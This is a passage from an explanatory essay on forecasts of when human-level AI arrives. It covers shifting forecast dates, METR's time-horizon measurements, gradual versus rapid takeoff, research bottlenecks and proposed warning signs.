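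The Forecasting Research Institute's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The dates assume that AI of this kind arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. An even chance by 2050 under that assumption is therefore roughly a 40% chance overall.

Several kinds of forecast have moved to earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. The AI Impacts date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. This shared shift is some evidence that progress has been faster than people expected, but forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts, so their errors are probably correlated. A date that can move by 13 years in one year is also too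 imprecise for detailed plans.

Recent milestones have surprised forecasters too. In 2025, a quarter of the institute's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as Navier–Stokes, by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes solution in 2026. If the proof is right, it probably came sooner than even the more confident experts expected.

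Extending a steady trend can also mislead. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the system completes half the time. In early 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about three and a half hours by March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over a year ahead of the trend. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

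### What gradual and rapid progress would look like

No one has a track record on the main question, because artificial general intelligence hasn't arrived. A forecaster could repeatedly predict the next year's test scores correctly and still be badly wrong about a singularity. Sarma and colleagues therefore trust measured trends, such as the growth in computing power, more than any predicted date. They also compare what the different accounts predict, which is more useful for telling them apart.

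On the gradual view, which is essentially Christiano's, companies would release each improvement and people would see its effects before the next one arrived. The world would already have changed a great deal by the time machines reached human level, and machines would then take years to get far beyond it. Forecasters would have many chances to correct their predicted dates.

On the rapid view, AI that can do most AI research compresses years of progress into months or weeks. This could happen inside a company before the new models have much effect on the economy, so someone watching productivity statistics or public products might see almost nothing until late. METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models continued a faster trend, which shows that outsiders can already be behind. But a doubled pace is far less than the rapid view predicts.

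Bottlenecks may also persist. AI might take over all AI research and still need a decade or more to become superintelligent, because ideas get harder to find or because new hardware and data take time. The share of research that AI does would rise even then, so a rising share isn't enough to predict a runaway. As Sarma and colleagues point out, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. A better test is how much AI improves for a given amount of computing power and human work.

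One suggested sign that people who expect a long wait should reconsider is AI doing more than half of AI research. Another is AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks. Both are easier to check than a predicted date for the singularity, at least for the companies that hold the data.

More data might not bring agreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the arguments that guests on a technology podcast made about whether AI threatens human survival. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, including how quickly new abilities would arrive, but rarely about the present state of AI.
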